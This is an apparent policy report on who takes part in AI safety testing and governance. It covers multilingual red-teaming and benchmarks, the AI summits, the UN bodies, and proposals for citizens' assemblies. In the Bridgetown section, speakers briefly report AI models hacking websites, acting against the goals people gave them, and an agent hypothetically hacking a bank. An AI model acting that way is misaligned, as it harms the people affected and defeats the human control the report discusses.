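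The exercise does show that bias turns up in ordinary use, and that local experts look for things an American test might leave out. Singapore held another round in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for leaks of private data from applications built on AI models, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

### How translation can hide an emergency

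Research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Speakers there called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Rachel Sibande, a Malawian who works on AI in Africa for the Gates Foundation, described how a chatbot could miss an emergency during childbirth (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026).

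Suppose a pregnant woman in Malawi tells a health chatbot in her own language that her waters have broken, which means she needs to go to a health facility. Her expression literally means "I have thrown away water" in English. A model that works mainly from English may misread this as a remark about housework and reply with a tip about saving water.

That reply contains nothing violent, illegal or offensive, so it would pass an ordinary safety test, but what it leaves out makes it dangerous.

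Translating an English test would not necessarily help. A literal translation of "My waters have broken" may be a phrase that no Malawian mother would use, and translating it back into English would not reveal the problem. The model could recognise the English idiom, which it treats as urgent, and pass the test by giving excellent advice, but still respond badly to the woman's own wording.

A useful test would start with the words mothers actually use, which midwives could collect. Graders would then check whether the chatbot's reply told the woman to get care immediately. The test should also include people who have literally thrown away some water, because otherwise a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would pass.

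Sibande was describing a risk rather than reporting a test result, but there is evidence of similar failures. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

### Building a test from the ground up

Samiksha, an Indian project, takes roughly this approach to health chatbots. Karya, which provides paid digital work to people with few opportunities, runs it with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and Microsoft Research India. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

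A translated test covers the harms chosen by whoever wrote the English original. For Samiksha, the researchers first interviewed five civil society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. The organisations explained what people ask and what an answer needs to get right.

Local people can take a larger part in testing by writing the questions themselves. In the institutes' joint test, native speakers corrected translations of other people's questions. In Samiksha, 15 data workers wrote questions in their own languages, based on their own lives and concerns. A question about a pregnancy might mention a mother-in-law's advice or the cost of reaching a clinic.

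The same workers then judged answers from three models for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy, using scales the researchers had developed with the organisations. AI judges also scored the answers. Their scores were very consistent but fell within a narrow range, while the workers used more of the scale and were more sensitive to wording and small factual differences.

The workers were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had been to university. They can say whether an answer makes sense to someone like them, but their judgments are less useful for predicting how an older farmer with little schooling would understand it. It is also doubtful that they can judge medical accuracy, since bad advice can be fluent and sound plausible. Another Indian evaluation, run by SimPPL on a Collective Intelligence Project platform, may be a better example to follow for medical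 accuracy, because 20 medical professionals reviewed its questions.

Samiksha has grown well beyond its pilot to include more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations, according to CIP. At the network's launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said the difficulty was doing such careful work for thousands of languages and repeating it as models change.

Whoever controls a test's questions and grades can repeat it on a new model and publish a result that the developer dislikes. The institutes put their prompts for the ten-language test in a public toolkit, so anyone can reuse them. But Adan and colleagues note that Kenya has no documented right to rerun the agent test it helped to write. They recommend that every participant in a joint test be free to publish separately and to keep using the material it helped create. However, a developer can train its next model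 on published questions, and that model may then score well without being any safer.

### African tests on borrowed computers

Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, has built several of the best-known tests in African languages, but it depends on others to run them. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and asked who designed each one, who controlled the computers and access to models, and how independent this left the African participants.

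| Project | Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test in ten languages | Singapore | Singapore | None |
| Joint test of agents | Singapore and Britain led, Kenya added tasks | The leaders | Minimal |
| Uhura (Masakhane) | African researchers | Outside providers, including OpenAI | Partial |
| AfroBench (Masakhane) | African researchers | Outside providers | Partial |
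| SAfriSenti | South African universities | Mainly the universities | High |
| Sunbird AI's speech test | A Ugandan organisation | The organisation, using a grant | High |

Uhura tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on science questions and truthfulness. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. The researchers translated the questions from English benchmarks, so even a test designed by Africans can carry American assumptions. AfroBench covers 64 languages but also adapted many tasks from English.

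Adan and colleagues admit that the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The two projects they rate highest also had easier tasks. One tested speech recognition, the other tested whether software can tell positive from negative text, and neither needed a frontier developer's permission. Testing whether a frontier model gives dangerous answers in Kinyarwanda would be much harder without the developer's cooperation.

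Even Masakhane was working on only 50 of more than 2,000 documented African languages when the network launched, according to Chenai Chair, who directs its African Language Hub. She also said that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak different Kiswahili, so a model that passes testing in one city may misunderstand people in the other.

The new network plans to build multilingual tests with CIP and Karya, classify gender-related harms, and study how well AI serves health workers. It also wants governments to use test results when they buy AI systems. Purchasing may give them more influence than asking to be consulted, because a company that wants a contract has a reason to fix the problems the tests find.

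### Which harms count as safety

The argument about languages is part of a larger one about what AI safety should cover. Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa, argues that international testing concentrates on what powerful models can do, such as deceive people or help with biological weapons. She says many of the harms Africans experience come instead from how institutions use AI. A model could pass every test for extreme risk and still cause these harms. For example, a credit-scoring system may exclude informal workers, or an automated welfare system may leave people with no way to appeal.

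Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, similarly objects that safety debates focus more on speculative dangers than present ones and that standard tests reward knowledge of American law and history. She suggests using regional exams, such as the West African school certificate. These exams would test knowledge more fairly, but a model that can pass an exam used in Ghana may still give people there dangerous advice.

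People who prioritize extreme risks can reply that these risks cross borders. An engineered disease that began in Europe could reach Kenya, and countries with fewer hospital beds would probably suffer more. Someone could use a model to attack a power grid from another continent. African countries therefore have a strong interest in tests for these dangers, even if other governments run them.

This is a good argument for continuing those tests, and Orembo accepts that the risks deserve serious attention. But it does not justify giving those tests nearly all the testing capacity, or letting a few countries decide what else to test. Another benchmark would not settle the disagreement between people who think a catastrophe is fairly likely, and so still want most of the money spent on preventing it, and people who give more weight to harms that are already happening.

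The safety institutes' joint tests covered privacy and ordinary crime, and Kenya brought fraud and impersonation into the test of agents, so it is also a slight overstatement to say that the institutes cannot see African harms. But the tests do not cover the bank or ministry that uses the model. Prompts cannot show whether someone wrongly refused a loan can appeal, and a financial regulator may be better placed than an AI safety institute to find out. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union, since few of the continent's 54 countries could afford their own.

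Testing in more languages also serves both agendas. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but agrees to in another language, the danger extends beyond the people who speak that language.

### What developers did, and who got paid

Few developers, if any, appear to have said publicly that these tests led them to change a particular model, filter or release. The strongest claim comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, which says its 2025 evaluations influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning, but doesn't name a model or describe a decision.

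The institutes ended their joint test by advising developers, among other things, to train and test on material written in each language rather than translated from English. But the report does not reveal which of the two models did worse, so neither Mistral nor Google faced much public pressure to respond. In Singapore's exercise, the companies agreed to have their models tested. The authorities published the results to flag blind spots, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*, but the published results do not show what the companies fixed.

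None of the 12 African projects documented access to a model before its release, so their results could influence only an update or the next version. Companies' incentives are also part of the problem. At the network's launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said of AI companies, "There is no penalty of not being safe."

The perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that developers have worked on other languages, but outside tests may not have influenced that work. A developer could show such influence by publishing a community's results from before and after a change, on questions the developer had not seen, and stating that the earlier results prompted the change.

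Contributors have been credited more often than they have been given influence. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both joint reports. Ten clinicians and researchers at African institutions are co-authors of a Spanish-led study of AI for reading pregnancy scans, but they are credited with collecting images, not with designing or analysing the test. SAfriSenti relied on volunteers to label its data.

Samiksha's pilot paid workers 10 rupees (about 11 US cents) for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 rupees for each answer they judged. Whether that is fair depends on how long the work took. A worker judging answers would earn 240 rupees an hour at five minutes per answer, or 120 at ten minutes. Everyone who wrote the paper works for one of the three partner organisations, and the paper identifies the five civil society groups only by number.

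At the pilot's rate, 100,000 human judgements would cost about $23,000 in wages. Recruitment, training and checking would add to that, but the wages are a small expense for a company that sells its model in India.

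## Who takes part in AI summits and United Nations processes

Kenya was able to add fraud to an international safety test because its government belongs to the network of AI safety institutes that ran the test. Most governments do not belong to the network and discuss AI safety at a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 and, since July 2026, in a United Nations forum open to every member state. Twenty-eight countries signed the first summit's declaration, and 163 sent delegations to the UN forum. But a country can send a minister without consulting anyone at home, so the participation of more countries does not mean that more of the public had a say.

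### Four summits

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first summit included the United States, China, three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American countries (Brazil and Chile). South Korea, France and India hosted later summits.

| Summit | Countries that signed the final statement | Access for civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | A few organisations at the roundtables |
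| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | By invitation |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | A steering committee and working groups, but restricted access to the main summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 90 | Working groups and official side events, but no entry on the day of the prime minister's speech |

The number of signatures grew partly because the statements required little of signatories. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, but the United States signed in New Delhi, where the commitments were voluntary and the declaration included no way to track them. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" across the summits, in which hosts increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but still exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions.

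Bletchley, the most exclusive summit, may have given its few outside guests the most influence. Jeni Tennison, who directs the British campaign group Connected by Data, argues in the Deccan Herald that the chair's summary reflected the views of the civil society groups there. A summary records what people in the room said, so this is weak evidence that the groups changed a decision. The general public could attend the New Delhi summit, but Tennison says that most attendees could not get into the main day's programme, and that the programme left no time for dialogue or dissent. Both accounts come from people who ran events alongside the New Delhi summit, and who saw the exclusion themselves but also want a larger role.

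Tennison's group put together a People's Panel of 11 members of the public, who followed events around the Bletchley summit and made recommendations. A panel this small can ask good questions, but it cannot represent Britain, let alone the other countries that signed the summit's declaration.

France consulted far more people before the Paris summit. By its organisers' count, an online consultation gathered views from more than 10,000 members of the public and about 200 expert organisations. The French government had already chosen five themes for the summit: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The final statement covers much the same themes in general terms. A respondent who asked for open AI, or for AI that uses less energy, can find that request in the text, but it would probably have been there without the consultation.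 Uptake of the public's views was therefore high, but the statement alone doesn't show whether those views influenced it.

Tennison calls the consultation a genuine attempt to gather views from around the world, but thinks the host's wish to promote French companies and attract investment drove the agenda. Few members of the public spoke at the summit itself, according to Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025). The summit's main financial result was a foundation for public interest AI, with 400 million euros over five years. Tennison compares this with the more than 200 billion dollars that investors put into AI in 2025 alone.

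The summit series has no permanent secretariat, so each host sets its own rules for participation. An organisation in Nairobi that learns the host and agenda late cannot raise travel money or prepare a submission in time. Hickok and colleagues note that Switzerland did not confirm it would host the 2027 summit until the New Delhi summit.

Some governments are absent too. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues), youth groups from countries including India, Ghana and Uzbekistan give three possible reasons: the hosts did not invite these governments, the governments lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda left out their concerns. The groups propose consulting the absent governments after each summit. This would cost little, but it would come too late to change that summit's statement, so it would mainly help shape the next agenda.

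### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which agrees on how to test advanced models and runs joint tests, is much smaller than the summits. It started in November 2024 with ten members.

| Region | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| Europe | Britain, France, the European Union |
| North America | Canada, the United States |
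| Africa | Kenya |
| Latin America, the Caribbean and the Middle East | None |

Kenya was the only member from Africa, which has about 1.5 billion people, while France had its own seat and was also represented through the EU's. India had no seat, although it has more people than all ten members combined, including the whole EU.

These gaps exist partly because a government cannot join without a team able to test models, and few poorer countries can afford one.

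### The UN scientific panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that cover all countries: a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss what to do about it.

The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call. They come from every region, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), EIN Presswire's copy of the UN's press release. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. The General Assembly allowed no more than two members of any nationality, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four seats between them, although their countries build nearly all frontier models.

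The members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments or compatriots. They can still contribute knowledge the panel would otherwise lack. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, who sits on the panel, said in November 2026 that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. The panel also stressed the value of testing in local languages in a paper, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

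### Who came to Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two small countries as an attempt to move attention away from the Western governments that usually dominate such meetings. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, said many states had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

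Attendance counts for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance differ. The co-chairs' official summary gives more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Soon after the meeting, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, gave figures of over 100 countries and 2,200 participants, according to a report by the Global Network Initiative. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* counts all 193 member states as participants, but although all were invited, apparently not all attended. The co-chairs' figures are the best available because the co-chairs had the registration records and two months to check them.

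The Berliner Zeitung reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in an AI debate before. That cannot be literally true if signing the New Delhi declaration counts as taking part. With 163 delegations in Geneva, at most 30 member states were absent, so at least 60 of the more than 90 signatories must have attended. Guterres's figure would mean that only 52 of the countries in Geneva had taken part in such a debate before. He may have meant a narrower kind of debate, and many delegations were surely new to the subject.

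The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website is available in the UN's six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Diplomats can usually work in one of these, but a speaker of Hindi, Bengali, Portuguese or Swahili who knows none of the six could not read the programme.

Organisations needed accreditation to attend, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Members of the public could watch online. These rules keep a meeting of thousands manageable, but a nurse in Malawi, for example, could take part only if an accredited organisation sent her.

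Travel was another barrier. Tammsaar acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue could not accommodate all member states and mentioned efforts to pay for people who could not otherwise travel. A list of recipients would show whether the money went to officials, who already had a seat, or to community groups.

Participants had little time to speak. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, their statements would have taken more than eight hours of the two-day meeting, not counting any time for the 1,000 organisations.

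### What became of the submissions

The UN consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society for six months before the Dialogue, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

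The contributors were self-selected, but their ranking still shows that governments do not necessarily share the priorities of other people who care about the subject. The governments' choice is also reasonable, because a country without trained staff or computers can do little about safety.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. Its first two areas of "emerging convergence" are AI's promise and wide-ranging implications, and the gaps between countries in computing power, skills and institutions, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists four themes that the organisers had announced beforehand, and the first two closely match these areas. Little can therefore be inferred from the summary's structure about the effect of the submissions.

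More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July. A second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, but the General Assembly had already decided in 2025 to hold a meeting there in 2027, so the process is not continuing because of the submissions.

The second Dialogue's co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on the main issues. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) warns that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

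### A government's seat and its public's voice

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of their technology. Bengio was the only outside speaker who did not come from the industry. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that, apart from member states' representatives, no women spoke, nor did anyone from the Global South or civil society. It suggests that the Council could easily have invited Ressa as well.

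Countries from the Global South sit on the Security Council, so their governments had a voice. Their publics may not have had one, because a government might have won an election in which nobody mentioned AI, or might not be elected at all. At a summit in Barbados in November, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, whose government is not elected, argued that AI should reflect the languages and cultures of the communities it serves. She also promoted her country's own AI models, including one for the Emirati dialect, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Her point about languages was a good one, but it is evidence of her government's views rather than the public's.

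A government could better represent its public's views at a summit by asking residents what its delegation should argue for, publishing the delegation's instructions, and reporting afterwards on what the delegation said and achieved. Residents could then see at what stage their views were dropped, even if other countries rejected them.

### Bridgetown, November 2026

Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said concern had grown because AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He told Goldberg in an interview, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that 135 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 the year before.

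Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that about 150 people were expected at the summit, while the Berliner Zeitung, citing advance UN information, gives a figure of over 250. The meeting was partly online, which may explain the difference. The organisers planned no negotiated agreement. One roundtable dealt with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

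Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government needs a way to switch off AI systems it has bought. A country of under 300,000 people has little power to impose such terms alone, but several Caribbean governments buying together might be able to.

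The hosts' closing call urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of computer chips, and asked for support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres wants member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, but his term ends in December, so he will not be in office to see it through. He had also proposed a fund for AI capacity, with a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges, but the hosts' call names no donors.

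Guterres asked for countries to be able to test AI in local contexts, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). This could help communities take part in testing if the money reaches people outside ministries. The main requests from Bridgetown concern what governments can build and buy. Two other proposals would let ordinary people take part directly in international decisions.

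### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to link local discussions to UN meetings and the AI summits. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and about 30 organisations support the campaign, including Ugandan Women in AI, India's Digital Empowerment Foundation and Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute.

Under the plan, local groups would use shared materials to hold community assemblies on AI. International bodies would create "docking points", places in their meetings where officials hear and respond to the results. In its report, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign also asks funders to pay for the assemblies and for the organisations that connect them to global meetings. The idea resembles the "distributed dialogue" in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), in which partners hold local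 dialogues within a common framework and a global report combines the findings.

The plan's main strength is that people could take part in their own language. Farmers in western Kenya could discuss loan apps in Luo with a facilitator they know, which no meeting in Geneva could offer. But someone would still have to translate and condense their conclusions for diplomats, and minority views could be lost in the process, as they could in Canada's consultation.

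Selection is harder because assemblies will happen where there are groups able to run them. Suppose 100 assemblies report their results, 60 of them in rich countries, which have about a sixth of the world's people. If 70% of the assemblies in rich countries and 30% of the others want slower AI development, 54 of the 100 are in favour. Weighting the two groups by population lowers that share to about 37%. The campaign would have to decide which number to present, or whether to present only arguments.

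The Effective Altruism Forum post *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* predicts that AI safety will not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries unless somebody raises it. Organisers could put it in the briefing, but that would steer the discussion towards one side of the dispute over which harms count as safety. It would be fairer to brief every assembly on both extreme risks and everyday harms, and let the members decide how to divide their time.

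Under the plan, officials at a docking point would have to hear, consider and engage with the evidence, but they would still make the decision. That would count as listening only if they also replied to particular proposals with reasons. The Dialogue makes no binding rules, so even a well-received proposal might only be mentioned in a co-chairs' summary.

According to the campaign's report, accountability will come from communities auditing AI systems, from "hard civic power", and from companies' need for public acceptance. This could work locally, where residents can campaign against a data centre or demand that a hospital stop using a faulty chatbot, but they have much less power over a training run in California.

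Workshops to design the toolkit for the assemblies took place online, in San Francisco and in Washington in September 2026, less than eight months before the New York Dialogue. The Geneva summit follows in June 2027. Small assemblies could meet in time, but the UN would need to act soon to create slots for their conclusions.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to help decide how fast frontier AI should advance. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Andrew Sorota and former Taiwanese minister Audrey Tang argued for choosing citizens by lot to govern AI. In September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should slow down, Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies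 and national governments.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), Landemore and Tang argue that AI companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because each fears that a rival will carry on. The American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will take the hare.

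Some invented payoffs for one company show how the game works.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so it should slow down only if p is above 75%. More rivals make a shared slowdown harder to achieve. If five rivals are each independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do is only 59% (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), so the company races even though everyone would prefer a shared slowdown.

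Landemore and Tang say the way out is for companies and governments to have verification that the others are keeping their word, and a witness that all sides believe. They intend the assembly to be that witness. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, but evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits will not reassure a rival government.

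The argument depends on the game being a stag hunt. Suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, because the lead brings military or commercial dominance. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and trust doesn't change that. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and escaping it requires penalties or some other change in the payoffs.

The reactions of the US and Chinese governments suggest that neither sees a shared slowdown as the best outcome. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry criticised fearmongering and "vicious competition", according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). An assembly might still help by changing governments' incentives, since a government that races against the clear wishes of its public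 could lose political support. That pressure would be weaker in China, where voters cannot remove the government.

### How the assembly would work

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a broader plan for public consultation on AI. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini would first ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and what it should never do. Within months, language models would turn the answers into a draft set of principles. Groups of people would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

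The first stage would reach people quickly but miss everyone who does not use the assistants. Landemore accepts this, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison is less reassuring than she intends, because American women did not win a constitutional right to vote until 1920, 133 years after men drafted the constitution.

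She also admits that the AI models could distort the answers. She cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Using several models and reporting results by region would help, though a few companies would still control all the models.

A lottery for the final assembly would produce a very different group from the people who now decide. In an assembly of 1,000 drawn in proportion to population, about 180 members would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Barbados would have about a 3% chance of getting a member. Organisers could reserve places for small states, but that would give each of their residents more weight than each Indian. Recruiting 170 people at random in China would also be difficult without the government's permission,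 and those recruited might not feel free to criticise its policy.

Members of a world assembly would probably need dozens of languages. Direct interpretation among 30 languages involves 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2). Organisers would therefore have to use a common language such as English as an intermediate step, which is cheaper but passes some speeches through two interpreters. The EU has shown that people can deliberate across many languages. Ten European Citizens' Panels have brought together about 2,000 randomly selected people, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. But the EU has a large interpreting service and 24 official languages, while a world assembly would need interpreters for languages into which few people have ever translated a technical briefing on AI.

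Landemore wants the UN to convene the global assembly, but national governments run the UN, so it would be hard to keep the assembly independent of them. One solution would be for the UN to provide money and official status while an outside body chose the members and wrote the briefing.

### Speed, sovereignty and enforcement

Landemore proposes the faster stages because a full global assembly would take years. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels chosen by lot can reconvene quickly. Recruiting and teaching people for the first meeting would still take time.

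Another essay, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, offers a more convincing answer by assigning different decisions to different bodies. Assemblies are good at deciding how much risk society should accept and at reviewing whether institutions later acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing technical faults or handling emergencies, but they can set limits on emergency powers in advance, and inspectors could then judge whether a particular training run calls for those powers.

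Holding an assembly too early also carries a risk. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s that treated climate change as a problem for later. Governments might have cited its conclusion for decades. Landemore's plan partly addresses this risk because later stages can replace earlier ones, but those later stages would need funding.

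Critics of any international slowdown object on grounds of sovereignty. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify a slowdown in China, so an agreement would in practice restrain only the United States. It also expects the committee in charge to be made up of the AI experts who called for a slowdown. Choosing members by lottery would address the concern about who sits on the committee but not the one about verification, because assembly members can only report what inspectors are allowed to see. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* suggests checking the most capable systems by monitoring computing power, as nuclear inspectors monitor reactors, which would require Chinese and American consent.

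Landemore does not expect courts to enforce the result. She compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades although many signatories violate it. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to chips and computing power. This threat would work poorly against the United States, the country that matters most, because its companies design most of the advanced chips and own much of the computing power that others want.

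Governments outside the two leading countries might have more leverage as buyers. Head Topics reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier AI by the time of the Bridgetown summit. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal for such countries to admit AI products to their markets only if the developers accept pre-release testing and independent audits. If those governments promised to consider an assembly's recommendations when setting the conditions, developers would have a commercial reason to pay attention to the recommendations. The governments could make that promise at the Geneva summit in June 2027 without waiting for the United States or China.

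## Reviews and case comparisons of whether participation changes decisions

Governments made promises to citizens' assemblies long before anyone proposed one on AI, and political scientists have traced what happened to many of the assemblies' recommendations. Governments often adopt proposals from the public, especially cheap ones that fit existing policy. Few studies try to show that a government would have decided differently without the public, which is much harder to show than adoption.

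The best test is an experiment that randomly assigns how communities make a decision. The economist Benjamin Olken ran one in 49 Indonesian villages, which chose local development projects either through meetings of local representatives or by direct vote. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) reports that the villagers who voted were far more satisfied and knew more about the projects, but the projects differed much less. People can like a process that hardly changes what they get, so participants' praise for a company forum is weak evidence of its effect on the product.

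Researchers cannot assign national assemblies at random, so they usually compare documents. *How Do Mini-Publics Affect Public Policy?* (Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts, 2023) compares the government's position before a mini-public with the recommendation and the later policy. If a recommendation repeats what the government already intended, its adoption counts as uptake but is not evidence of influence. The method works only where the government clearly recorded its earlier position.

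### Mini-publics and the proposals governments keep

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) is the largest collection of cases. It covers 289 mini-publics and similar processes but has information on implementation for only 55. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 42 of those 55 (76%), including all of them in 20. In 6 cases, they had carried out none.

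The 234 cases without information could change these figures substantially. If authorities carried out half or less of the recommendations in all of those cases, the 76% would fall to about 15%. If they carried out more than half in every one, it would rise to about 95%. The lower figure seems more realistic than the higher one, because organisers have more reason to keep records when a government follows the recommendations.

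In *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (2021), Vincent Jacquet and Ramon van der Does review how researchers study the effects of mini-publics on policy. They distinguish three kinds of consequence: decisions that match the recommendations, officials' consideration of the recommendations, and lasting changes to how an institution makes policy. Studies that count only matching decisions will miss cases where officials considered the recommendations carefully but rejected them.

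Their other systematic review, *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, found 60 studies from 1999 to 2018 on how small-scale deliberation affects participants in the long term and how it affects people who did not take part. They judged the evidence for most of these effects to be tentative. The effects on non-participants matter for any assembly meant to put pressure on a government or AI company, because the pressure has to come from the millions of people who did not attend.

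In *Cherry-Picking Participation* (2018), Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities and recorded whether the authorities adopted, changed or dropped them. A proposal's cost, how far it challenged existing policy, and its support within the municipality all strongly affected what happened to it. Proposals also did better when they came from participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money, or from higher-quality processes, though the process mattered less than the features of the proposal itself.

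Font and colleagues used a multilevel analysis, which accounts for proposals from the same process sharing a mayor, a budget and an organiser. Without it, 20 ideas adopted by one enthusiastic mayor would count as 20 independent successes. If each process produced 20 proposals and the correlation between their outcomes was 0.2, for example, the 571 proposals would provide about as much information as 119 independent ones (571 ÷ [1 + 19 × 0.2] ≈ 119).

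The study shows only associations, and participants may have known what their town could afford before they made their proposals. Many of the processes also took place around the 2008 financial crisis, when Spanish towns had little money, so cost may have mattered more than usual. Even so, the result suggests that adoption rates can overstate the effect of participation, because cheap, familiar and internally popular proposals are the ones an authority would most likely have adopted without asking anybody.

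### Comments on American regulations

US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them, and explain the basis of the final rule. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. Because agencies publish both the proposed and final rules, researchers can compare them with what commenters wanted.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Although agencies had a legal duty to consider everybody's comments, they appeared to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted but did not appear to do the same for other kinds of commenters.

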